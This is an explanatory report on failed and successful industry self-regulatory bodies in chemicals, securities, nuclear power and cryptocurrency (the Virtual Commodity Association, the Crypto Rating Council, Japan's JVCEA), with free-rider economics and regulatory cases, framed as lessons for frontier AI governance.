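# Failed Self-Regulatory Bodies in Crypto, Online Lending and Ad Tech, and Their Lessons for Frontier AI

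## How industry self-regulation works and how it fails

In industry self-regulation, companies in one trade write rules for their own conduct and find some way to hold one another to them. American stockbrokers, chemical makers and nuclear plant operators all have bodies of this general kind. Since the late 1990s, companies in online lending, cryptocurrency and ad tech (the software that targets and places online ads) have tried it too, and many of the bodies they founded dissolved, became inactive or lost their role to a statute. The few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have since made pledges and founded bodies of their own.

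The arrangements differ mainly in how far firms can be compelled to follow the rules. The weakest is the company pledge, in which one firm makes a public promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can drop it at will. Next is the voluntary body, an industry group that has no legal powers and that firms can join or leave freely. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for an industry and enforces them on its members. Some voluntary bodies do enough enforcement to count as SROs. A supervised SRO is recognised and overseen by a public regulator, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA, the body for US stockbrokers. The strongest is the public regulator, a state agency that applies the law to every firm whether or not the firm agrees.

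### Why firms write rules for themselves

One motive for self-regulation is fear of legislation. The trade association behind the US chemical industry's code was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful government regulation. In simulations described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), the side favouring regulation won in 68% of cases when there was no self-regulation. That fell to 4% when most of the industry adopted demanding rules, and to 16% when most of it adopted undemanding ones. The percentages come from modelled contests and shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the small gap between 4% and 16% is worrying because it means a code that requires little of its members gets most of the political protection, presumably at much lower cost.

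Firms also want customers and neighbours to trust them. Jennifer Nash, writing on trade-association codes in a National Academies volume, observed that environmental codes appeared only in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was one example. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

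The last of the usual motives is to shut out bad actors, whose scandals damage the whole industry's reputation. A body with a real entry test lets careful firms distinguish themselves from careless ones. Established firms can also use the test to set themselves apart from competitors, and it is hard to tell from outside which purpose it serves. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, compares chemical makers that cleaned up voluntarily to discourage new rules with DuPont, which used its environmental efforts to encourage new rules that raised its rivals' costs.

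### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose an industry has ten firms, and each can spend 3 million a year on safety. Each firm's spending raises public trust in the industry, which is worth 1 million to every firm, including the one that spent the money. So 3 million of spending produces 10 million of benefit across the industry. If all ten firms spend, each spends 3 million and receives 10 million, for a net gain of 7 million.

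Now take one firm deciding alone. Its 3 million brings back only 1 million to itself, and the other 9 million goes to its competitors. Complying therefore costs it 2 million, whatever the others do:

| Other firms that comply | This firm's result if it complies | This firm's result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 million | 0 |
| 4 | +2 million | +4 million |
| 9 | +7 million | +9 million |

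All ten firms face the same payoffs, so they all hold back and end up with nothing, when each could have had 7 million. Economists call this free riding.

With these payoffs, only two things change a firm's choice. One is a penalty for breaking the rules, which has to exceed 2 million if the body catches every breach and 8 million if it catches one in four. The other is a credible threat of law. Suppose a statute would cost each firm 10 million, and legislators will pass it if the code visibly fails. Complying becomes cheaper once a firm's shirking raises the chance of the statute by more than 20 percentage points. If the statute looks remote, or certain to pass whatever the firm does, the threat has no effect and complying still leaves the firm 2 million worse off.

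Expulsion is a weak penalty. A firm that the other nine throw out still benefits from the trust that their spending creates, so it loses only if membership itself is worth more than 2 million to it. A large firm with a famous name may gain 3 or 4 million from its own spending, in which case it will spend even if no other firm does. King and Lenox make this point about DuPont in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). DuPont depended so heavily on the chemical industry's reputation that joining was worthwhile whatever other firms did. This helps to explain why large, well-known companies found these bodies and obscure ones stay out.

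Some scholars think this calculation is too pessimistic. They argue that a body without formal penalties can still change conduct because executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, a shared code gradually changes what managers consider normal, and meetings spread inexpensive ways to improve. The chemical industry provided a good test of this idea.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme, which had ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide the amount. Each firm assessed its own progress once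 a year and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but one of its own board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study it had expelled nobody.

King and Lenox measured how the programme affected pollution. They used the emissions reports that US plants have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of those firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and because members were large, they owned roughly a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each narrow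 branch of the industry each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved, allowing for size, public visibility, specialisation in chemicals and how dirty each firm was at the start.

Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members, and members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. A stricter model that compares each firm with itself over time showed no significant effect in either direction, but its estimate depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

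There are other reasons for caution. The models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions. Members may have reported more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members' cuts sped up after 1990 while members' continued at their old pace. The programme may have done more for non-members, by drawing attention to them. Still, the association was rich and long established and had a strong reason to act, so peer pressure and shared norms had about as good a chance of working as they are likely to get, and no gain from membership showed up.

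The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry's representative responded to the research by saying the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists the features that effective programmes share as outside coercion, impartial compliance checks and a forum for revising the rules.

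*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. It follows US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Those with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that a code may not reform the worst firms.

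Facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, which seems to conflict with the ten-firm example. The most likely explanation is that threats get firms to sign, but some of the firms that sign under pressure never intend to do more. After firms sign, the chance that someone will check is what changes their conduct. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

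### Two bodies that lasted

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, can shut firms out of the industry, a penalty that Responsible Care lacked. It is a private non-profit corporation, but any firm that wants to do securities business with the American public must join. It had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. FINRA writes rules, which the SEC can approve, change or veto, and it examines firms, brings cases and punishes violations. FINRA's *Key Statistics* records 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, and from 2020 to 2024 FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 individuals. Expulsion is rare, but a firm that loses membership loses its business, which is worth far more than it could save by cutting corners. FINRA does not rely on fines for its operating budget,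 which assumes no fine revenue, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Fines that year came to $74.2 million.

This power came with steadily closer government control. According to a Cato Institute commentary on proposals to copy FINRA for AI, Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted government to keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably never fired. In 1975, after the private bodies had fallen short of what the market needed, Congress gave the SEC much wider authority over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

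The courts are now considering whether even that is enough. FINRA expelled Alpine Securities with immediate effect, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that this probably violated the constitutional limits on handing government power to private parties. The court reasoned that expulsion from FINRA amounts to expulsion from the industry, so a review weeks or months later comes too late (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). The ruling was preliminary and left Alpine's wider challenge open. In June 2026 another appeals court ruled for FINRA, holding that the owner of a member firm could not escape its authority by never registering, though the judges also raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026).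 Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA as a whole is unconstitutional because its officials were not appointed in the way the Constitution requires. Neither ruling accepted that argument, but it is fairly clear that the law requires more government supervision of private bodies that can impose harsher penalties.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted without compulsory membership. US utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, and every company licensed to operate a commercial nuclear plant has belonged ever since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, describes how INPO works in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), part of which INPO wrote. Teams that include staff from other utilities visit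 each plant about every two years, watch crews handle simulated emergencies, and score the plant from 1 to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the result in person. If a utility will not fix a serious problem, INPO goes to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and as a last resort can suspend the utility's membership.

On paper, that looks much like the velvet glove, and utility executives fill most of INPO's board. The difference is that the industry's insurer and the NRC are also watching. The insurer receives the evaluation reports, and the results affect what members pay. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox add that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They also point out that the industry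 had few companies and that regulation had reduced competition among them. Each utility also knew that one more accident anywhere could ruin all of them. In terms of the ten-firm example, that makes a firm's own share of the benefit unusually large.

INPO's effectiveness is harder to judge because it keeps plant scores confidential. Its own report credits the model with four decades of improvement, but INPO has an interest in saying so. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, provides better evidence from outside INPO. He cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and quotes the NRC's chair calling its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He also reports a new weakness in INPO's membership. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors,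 only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, and several of the others were start-ups with no commitment to join.

### Failure patterns and endings

Seven failure patterns recur among the bodies that did not last:

- Partial coverage: the firms most likely to do harm stay outside the body.
- No penalty: breaking the rules costs a member little or nothing.
- Self-checking: members, or people who depend on them, judge whether members comply.
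- Fading threat of law: members put in less effort once legislation looks unlikely.
- Founder misconduct: leading members turn out to have broken the rules themselves.
- Slow rule-making: standards arrive after the harm, or after the regulator's deadline.
- Cartel exposure: competition law treats the agreed rules as collusion.

Fixing one of these failures can cause another. King and Lenox note that American competition law often limits the penalties an industry may impose on its own members, so a voluntary body that starts penalizing members to fix the no-penalty pattern increases its risk of being treated as a cartel. FINRA can impose heavy penalties because a statute and a public regulator back it, and most voluntary bodies have neither.

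A self-regulatory body can end in four ways. It collapses when it dissolves or its members abandon it. It becomes inactive when it survives on paper, perhaps with a working website, but no longer writes or enforces rules. It is displaced when binding law or a public regulator replaces the industry's own rules. It is absorbed when another organisation takes over its members, staff or standards and continues some of the work under its own name. These endings can overlap, since a body may be inactive for years before a statute displaces it.

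## Two American crypto bodies: the Virtual Commodity Association and the Crypto Rating Council

In 2018 no federal agency supervised ordinary cryptocurrency trading in the United States. This trading takes place on the spot market, where a customer pays for bitcoin and receives it at once, whereas a futures contract fixes a price for a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, had classed bitcoin as a commodity in 2015, but American law leaves spot trades in commodities largely unregulated. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the New York exchange Gemini, gave the usual reasoning for this in Gemini's *A Proposal for a Self-Regulatory Organization for the U.S. Virtual Currency Industry* (2018). Spot trades settle immediately and often have a commercial purpose, as when a farmer sells grain, so they attract little speculation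 and are hard to manipulate. They pointed out that crypto, by contrast, had few settled commercial uses, strong speculative interest, many individual traders and very low trading costs.

The CFTC could still sue over fraud or manipulation in the spot market, but only after it had happened. It had no general power to license spot exchanges, inspect them or tell them how to look after customers' coins. That work fell to the states. New York had granted Gemini a trust company licence, and other exchanges relied mainly on money-transmitter licences, which they had to obtain state by state.

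Firms also did not know which tokens were securities. A platform that trades securities has to register with the SEC, and whether a token is a security depends on the Howey test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1946. Under that test, a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Bitcoin buyers do not rely on the efforts of a company. Many other tokens were much harder to classify because start-ups sold them to raise money and promised to build something with the proceeds.

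Exchanges set up the Virtual Commodity Association (VCA) to supervise spot trading in coins that counted as commodities, and the Crypto Rating Council to work out which tokens were securities.

### The Virtual Commodity Association

The Winklevoss brothers published their proposal on 13 March 2018 for a non-profit SRO, funded by member fees, that would cover exchanges, custodians and firms that trade coins privately with clients. Members would promise in writing to follow eight "Sound Practices" and certify their compliance every year. They would keep their finances sound, publish trading data, control conflicts of interest, enforce rules of conduct on their markets, and maintain good cybersecurity and records. They would also watch for manipulation, share what they found with one another, report fraud to the CFTC and other regulators, and check that they were not listing security tokens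 without a licence.

The proposal went further than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. The VCA would periodically examine members, report on whether each was complying, and impose "agreed upon sanctions" on those that were not. But the brothers left for later who would conduct the examinations, how large the penalties would be, and how many directors would be independent. They modeled the VCA on the National Futures Association, the SRO for the US derivatives industry, which polices a market that the CFTC already regulates. The VCA would have had to work with the CFTC in a market that the agency had no power to supervise.

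Gemini had a commercial reason to want such a body. The SEC had twice rejected the brothers' requests to approve a bitcoin fund that ordinary investors could buy through a stock exchange, the second time in July 2018. The law firm Proskauer noted that the SEC, citing public comments, had concluded that bitcoin exchanges could not prevent fraud and manipulation. The firm said a working VCA would answer many of those concerns. The founders would therefore have a better chance of getting a fund approved if regulators came to trust spot exchanges, whether or not the VCA's rules changed how any exchange behaved.

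In August 2018 Gemini, Bitstamp (based in Luxembourg), bitFlyer (Japan) and Bittrex (Seattle) formed the Virtual Commodity Association's working group. In Gemini's *Joining the Virtual Commodity Association* (2018), its founders, the Winklevoss brothers, announced that they had "decided to join" the body they had proposed five months earlier. The group's interim executive director was Maria Filipakis, a former New York regulator who had helped draft the state's virtual currency rules. According to the press release in Markets Media's *Virtual Commodity Association Preps for First Meeting*, the four exchanges planned an independent board and would begin by discussing membership, best practices and staffing. The American exchanges Coinbase and Kraken were not in the group. Gemini had handled little more than 1% of bitcoin trading worldwide in December 2017.

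Almost a year later the VCA set up six committees, on money laundering, custody and security, enforcement, insurance, market integrity and tax. Gemini's *VCA Working Towards SRO Designation, Stands up Six Committees* (2019) lists their leaders, nearly all from law and consulting firms, with the tax post still vacant. The president of the board was Yusuf Hussain, Gemini's head of risk, and the secretary was bitFlyer's head of legal affairs. If the VCA had begun examining members, it would have been examining the employers of its own president and secretary. Hussain wrote that there was still "a long way to go".

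The latest clear trace of the VCA is a meeting of the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee on 26 February 2020. CFTC's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2020) record Hussain telling the committee that the VCA had not yet been designated an SRO and wanted to continue discussions with the agency. The slides for the talk, Virtual Commodity Association's *Enhancing Trust and the Integrity of Crypto-Asset Markets*, profile only Gemini and bitFlyer as founding members. They list adopting rules and examining exchanges as work for a committee but report no results from either. The VCA had a board, committees and a website, but there is no sign that it later won SRO status or ever audited or disciplined a member, so it is best described as inactive.

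The CFTC was not hostile to the idea. *Risk and Regulation at Gemini Trust Co., Inside and Out* (Knutson and Kutler, 2020) reports that one of its commissioners, Brian Quintenz, had argued for years for such a private body because there was so little federal oversight of crypto trading. The obstacle was probably legal. Jeff Bandman of Global Digital Finance, a similar industry group, told the February meeting that firms would be encouraged if the CFTC authorised an SRO to act under its supervision. But the CFTC could hardly delegate authority over spot crypto markets that it did not have. *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules* (Lang and Shakil, 2026) notes that the agency has long wanted this authority and that only Congress can grant it.

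Without that backing, a strict body had little power over its members. Another commissioner, Dan Berkovitz, asked the panel whether firms would accept surveillance and enforcement or "gravitate to organizations that do not have this authority". Firms could join Global Digital Finance, where members certified their own compliance with a code of conduct that only about half had adopted, or the Association for Digital Asset Markets, where members signed a code. Hussain replied that the VCA fully intended to have enforcement powers but wanted a level playing field. In effect, the VCA wanted the CFTC to solve the free-rider problem before the VCA began inspecting anyone.

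### What regulators alleged against Gemini

Gemini proposed the VCA and supplied its president, so Gemini's record is a fair way to judge the project. The CFTC sued Gemini in June 2022 over events in the second half of 2017, just before the brothers published their plan.

The case concerned one of the first bitcoin futures contracts, which the Cboe Futures Exchange launched in December 2017. The contract settled in cash, using a bitcoin price set by an auction on Gemini, which gave traders a reason to manipulate the auction. A trader holding futures on 1,000 bitcoins gains $100,000 for every $100 that the auction price rises, and in a thin auction a few purchases might be enough to raise it. The law forbids exchanges to list contracts that are easy to manipulate, but it lets them self-certify that a new contract complies and start trading it a day later. CFTC staff questioned Gemini and others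 before the launch, in what the agency called a "heightened review".

Gemini assured the CFTC that traders had to fund every order in full in advance, which would make manipulation expensive. Duke University's *CFTC Complaint Against Gemini Reveals Weaknesses in the Agency's Approach* (2022) summarises the complaint, in which the CFTC alleged that:

- A company controlled by Gemini's two principals lent digital assets, unsecured and at low interest, to selected trading firms to increase volume on the exchange and in the auction.
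- Gemini credited some customers with money or coins for use in the auction, and in some cases took them back immediately afterwards.
- In one auction in December 2016, about 70% of the volume came from a single participant trading with itself.
- Gemini gave some traders undisclosed fee deals, and certain customers made millions of dollars from rebates by trading large volumes among themselves.

Gemini agreed to pay $5 million in January 2025, two weeks before the trial was due to start, without admitting or denying liability (Bloomberg, *Winklevoss twins’ Gemini to pay $5M in CFTC settlement*, 2025). The court issued a permanent injunction and found that Gemini had made statements about advance funding, self-trading, rebates and trading volume that it reasonably should have known were false or misleading (CFTC, *Gemini Trust Ordered to pay $5 Million*, 2025).

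Under new leadership, the CFTC later concluded that it would not have sued Gemini under its current standards (Srinivasan, 2026, *US federal court rejects CFTC, Gemini bid to undo $5 million settlement*), and it joined Gemini in asking the court to cancel the order. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused in October 2026 (Faridi, 2026, *Federal Judge Rejects Gemini And CFTC Joint Bid To Vacate $5 Million*), so the settlement stands.

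The SEC brought a separate case over Gemini Earn, a programme in which customers lent their coins to a firm called Genesis for interest. Customers lost access to the coins, and the SEC treated the product as a test of whether crypto lending involves securities. Baker McKenzie's *The Rise and Fall of the SEC's Case Against the Winklevoss's Gemini* (2026) describes how the case was dismissed after customers got back the same number of coins they had lent. Someone who had lent one bitcoin got back one bitcoin, whose price had risen by more than $50,000 between January 2023 and May 2024. The question of whether crypto lending involves securities is still open.

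The case doesn't show that Gemini was unusually bad for its industry. In February 2020 the data company CryptoCompare ranked it second for safety among more than 165 trading venues. Hussain joined Gemini around the start of 2018, after the events in the CFTC's complaint. But the case does reflect badly on the VCA's design. The false statements concerned market transparency, manipulation and honesty towards regulators. The Sound Practices covered all three, but the VCA's routine check on them was to be a yearly certificate from the member. Outsiders had warned for some time that Gemini's auction was too thin, yet the CFTC's heightened review missed the problem, and the agency took four and a half years to sue. An industry committee without the power to demand documents would probably not have done better.

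### The Crypto Rating Council

Eight companies founded the Crypto Rating Council in 2019: Anchorage, Bittrex, Circle, Coinbase, DRW Cumberland, Genesis Trading, Grayscale and Kraken. Coinbase led the group. Bittrex was the only one of the VCA's four exchanges to join. Anchorage Digital's *Anchorage Joins Leading Companies to Form Crypto Rating Council* describes a "member-operated" body that would rate tokens using SEC guidance and court decisions, because analysing each token separately was difficult and expensive. The council set no rules of conduct and had no inspectors. Each company could still decide which tokens to support, and the SEC did not endorse the ratings.

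The council used a points system to place each token on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the token had few or no features of a security, and a 5 meant it clearly was one. Bitcoin, litecoin and the dollar-linked coin dai scored 1. Ether, XRP, EOS, maker and augur scored in between. The council did not publish a 5 for any token, according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase-Led Crypto Ratings Council Draws Skepticism From Legal Experts*.

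Lawyers immediately asked what the middle scores meant, since a token sale either falls under securities law or does not. Stephen Palley of Anderson Kill said a 3.5 had no clear meaning. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Brian Brooks, answered that tokens between 1 and 5 had some characteristics of a security, but not enough for most members to consider them securities. That reduces the scale to a yes or no, with the dividing line just below 5. Every published score fell below that line, which suited the exchanges.

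XRP, the token associated with the payments company Ripple, shows how little protection such a score gave. The council put it below 5, so on Brooks's reading most members did not regard it as a security. The SEC sued Ripple, and a federal court held that the company had sold XRP as an investment contract in at least some of its sales. A 5 would not necessarily have been right either, because the ruling concerned how Ripple had sold the token, and there is a respectable argument that later trades between customers on an exchange are not securities transactions. The Howey test applies to a transaction, so the same token can meet it in one sale and not in another, and a single score for the token cannot reflect that difference.

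The members also had a conflict of interest, because they earned money from trading the tokens they rated. In Finextra's *Crypto exchanges form digital asset ratings agency*, Alex Lam of the crypto services company RockX warned that this could limit how long the council would be useful. Fran Strajnar of the data company Brave New Coin wanted banks and international law firms to join to make the ratings more objective. Brooks acknowledged that members "do have an interest" in listing more tokens, but said they would not list blatant securities because the fines and other penalties would be too costly.

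That is a reasonable answer for blatant securities, but exchanges could identify those without a rating council. The council was useful in the doubtful cases, where a member could earn trading fees for years before a court decided the matter. The defence also relied entirely on the SEC, because the council had no penalty of its own if the SEC stopped suing.

Outsiders couldn't check the results either, because the council had not published the weights and calculations behind its scores. Palley warned that people suing an exchange might demand the council's internal analysis, and that a judge might ask why the exchange had listed a token its own council had scored 3.5. He also raised "anti-competitive cartel concerns", since competing exchanges were jointly judging products they all sold.

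Gary Goldsholle, a former SEC official, told CoinDesk that shared ratings could help smaller firms that could not afford the depth of analysis the SEC expected, and that a single point of contact for token issuers would be useful. But he too wanted to see more of the reasoning behind the scores.

### The SEC's case against Coinbase

The SEC sued Coinbase, the council's leading member, in 2023, accusing it of operating without the registrations that securities law requires. Unlike the SEC's case against the exchange Binance, the suit did not allege fraud. The dispute was therefore close to the one the council had tried to settle in advance, over whether tokens on the platform were securities and what followed if they were.

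SKrypto's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field*, a commentary from the law firm Seward & Kissel (one of whose lawyers had led the VCA's enforcement committee), interprets an early ruling as a sign that the SEC would win its case against Coinbase. But the SEC dropped the case on 27 February 2025. It had set up a Crypto Task Force a month earlier to develop a regulatory framework, and it said that dropping the case would help that work and did not reflect any view of the merits. The parties agreed that the SEC could never bring the same case again.

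The SEC's critics had a point about the years before, when a company that wanted to comply could not easily find out how. SKrypto argues that the agency had given firms little guidance beyond its lawsuits, and that its invitations to "come in and register" were largely illusory. But the dismissal changed no law. Courts had found that several tokens were sold as securities, and private investors and state attorneys general could still sue.

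The dismissal weakened the main incentive that was supposed to keep the Crypto Rating Council's members honest. Brooks had argued in 2019 that fear of penalties would stop exchanges from listing obvious securities. Six years later the SEC dropped a case it seemed likely to win against the company Brooks had been speaking for, without collecting a penalty. Members would reasonably have concluded that judging doubtful tokens leniently had become less risky. The threat of law faded in a slightly different way here, because the statute stayed in place but the SEC stopped enforcing part of it.

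### Who polices spot trading in late 2026

The industry spent these years asking Congress for a statute. The main bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would have divided crypto between the SEC and the CFTC and given the CFTC most of the control. It passed the House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, where it failed a procedural vote, 49 to 50, on 15 September 2026 and was still stuck in mid-November. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics thought the industry preferred the CFTC because it is far smaller and would be more lenient. Industry executives denied this. Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, called the lack of clear oversight for tens of millions of investors "an abomination".

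Three weeks after the vote, the CFTC proposed to do what it could under existing law, which gives it authority over retail trades made with borrowed money, known as leveraged or margined trades. Its plan would create a new category of exchange, the "crypto asset market", for platforms that offer such trades. These platforms would have to have controls against manipulation and prove that they hold the reserves they claim, and customers would trade through brokers registered with the CFTC. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) adds that the plan could also cover some purchases that customers pay for in full, if the exchange offered them leverage and they did not use it. Some genuine spot trades would remain outside the plan. The CFTC is taking comments until 14 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives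 Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026), so the plan is still a proposal in early December.

| Activity | Who polices it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running a spot exchange for commodity coins | The states, mainly through money-transmitter licences |
| Fraud and manipulation in spot trading | The CFTC, after the event |
| Trading in tokens that are securities | The SEC, which has dropped its main registration case |
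| Bitcoin futures and other crypto derivatives | The CFTC |
| Leveraged retail trading | The CFTC, which has proposed detailed rules |

The gap that the VCA set out to fill in 2018 therefore remains, so neither a statute nor a public regulator has displaced the industry's own bodies. The CFTC's plan shares a weakness with them, because joining would be voluntary. The attraction for exchanges is that they could follow one set of federal rules instead of dozens of state ones, and the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, has spoken of interest from new entrants. Exchanges that joined would face a regulator with real powers, which the VCA never had. But an exchange that expects to fail an inspection could stay out, offer no leveraged trading and keep its state licences.

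## Japan's crypto exchange association, a self-regulator backed by law

Japan had a public regulator with power over spot exchanges, which the American crypto bodies lacked. Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange in Tokyo, went bankrupt in 2014, and two years later parliament amended the Payment Services Act. From April 2017 exchanges had to register with the regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), check customers' identities, explain their services and keep customers' assets separate from their own. This was one of the first regimes of its kind in the world, according to the Financial System Council's *Report by the Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2025). The council advises the government on financial law, and its report led to a reform that parliament passed in 2026.

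### The Coincheck theft

In January 2018 thieves stole tokens worth about $530 million from Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange. Coincheck had kept the tokens in a hot wallet, meaning the cryptographic keys for moving them were on computers connected to the internet. A cold wallet keeps the keys offline, but the 2017 rules did not require exchanges to use one.

The theft hurt trust in every exchange, including the careful ones. In February, 16 exchanges agreed to create a single body to oversee the market, according to SiliconANGLE's *Japan gives local cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status* (2018). That spring they founded the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association (JVCEA), now the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association. Aki, in Bitcoin Magazine, described it as an effort to protect investors' assets and win back local confidence. The association applied to the FSA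 for recognition in August and received it on 24 October 2018, a few weeks after another theft, at the exchange Zaif. All 16 exchanges then registered in Japan were members.

Two older trade groups still exist alongside the association, although SiliconANGLE called it their successor. One of them has been campaigning for changes to crypto taxes. The industry can therefore do at least some of its lobbying through other bodies, which makes it easier for the association to act as a regulator.

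### What the association can do

The association's authority comes from two laws. According to JVCEA, it is officially recognized under the Payment Services Act for ordinary crypto trading and under the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, Japan's main securities law, for crypto derivatives.

The association's most basic power is to write rules for its members. About twenty rules, with guidelines, took effect on the day it was recognized, and Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency Accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018) describes the main ones. Each exchange had to cap the amount of crypto it kept online and tell customers how it stored the keys. The rules also restricted advertising and sales to minors, banned insider trading, and provisionally limited margin positions to four times the customer's deposit. At that limit, a 25% price move against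 the customer would wipe out the deposit.

The association also reviews tokens. In 2018 a member needed its approval before selling any new token, whereas the American Crypto Rating Council only gave its members an opinion. The association's rules also prohibited tokens that keep no record of past transfers, because they make money laundering easier. From May 2020 the law reinforced this review by requiring exchanges to notify the FSA before changing the tokens they offered. Previously they could notify it afterwards.

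Once an exchange is running, the association monitors and audits it and handles customer complaints. Baker McKenzie wrote that any breach of the rules would bring disciplinary sanctions. The FSA still inspects the exchanges too.

Membership is formally voluntary, but under changes to the Payment Services Act that took effect in 2020, the FSA must refuse to register a company that neither belongs to the association nor has equivalent internal rules and a system for following them. Running an exchange without registration was a crime, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yen. An exchange that stays outside the association still has to pay for compliance and convince the FSA that its own rules are good enough. This removes most of the advantage of free riding among registered exchanges. Unlike the expelled firm in the ten-firm example, which no longer had to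 pay for compliance, a Japanese exchange that leaves the association saves little more than its membership fee.

### The FSA's warnings in 2021

Legal backing did not make the association work well. In July 2022 the Financial Times, in a story summarised by CoinDesk, reported on meeting minutes it had obtained. At two meetings in 2021, the FSA had given the association an "extremely stern warning". The association's anti-money-laundering rules were late, and the FSA could not see how it made decisions. The FSA also thought that poor communication between the association's leaders and members had led to poor management. The association's staff had formed a union to protect themselves, which the newspaper presented as a remarkable act of defiance in Japan.

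Masao Yanaga, a member of the association's board, said that it lacked resources and that the money-laundering rules were hard to implement without international data-sharing agreements. Under the international standard, known as the travel rule, an exchange that sends crypto for a customer has to tell the receiving exchange who the sender and recipient are. That is difficult if the receiving exchange is in a country that has not adopted the rule. But the data problem does not explain why the FSA could not follow the association's deliberations, or why the staff wanted a union.

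Part of the explanation is probably that members had too much influence. The working group's plans for the association in 2025 included keeping staff on loan from member firms out of decisions on individual tokens, and banning officers and employees from trading or holding crypto. The plans also included independent review committees, more staff and higher membership fees. These measures suggest that, four years after the warnings, the association still borrowed staff from the firms it policed and did not have enough money for its work, though they do not prove that anyone had biased a review.

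The need for competitors to agree may also have slowed the rules down. The association had about 40 member firms by 2022, and every new check on transfers would have cost them money and annoyed their customers. Outsiders can't judge how much this mattered, since even the regulator had trouble following the discussions.

The association responded that it was making improvements, and the FSA left its recognition in place. Parliament amended the law in 2022 rather than leaving the travel rule to the association, and since June 2023 exchanges have been legally required to send the information. The association was clearly slow to make rules, but the FSA noticed the delay while it was happening and could press for a remedy. No agency could give the Virtual Commodity Association a similar warning.

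### Why FTX Japan's customers got their assets back

FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, collapsed in November 2022, and most of its customers lost access to their money. Customers of its subsidiary FTX Japan could withdraw theirs starting in February 2023.

Most of the credit for protecting FTX Japan's customers belongs to statute. The Payment Services Act made the company keep customers' assets separate from its own. From May 2020, exchanges also had to hold customers' crypto in cold wallets as a general rule, and to guarantee any crypto in hot wallets with the same quantity of the same tokens of their own. Customers had a right to repayment ahead of other creditors. When the parent company failed, FTX Japan's customers could claim against a separate pool of assets in Japan.

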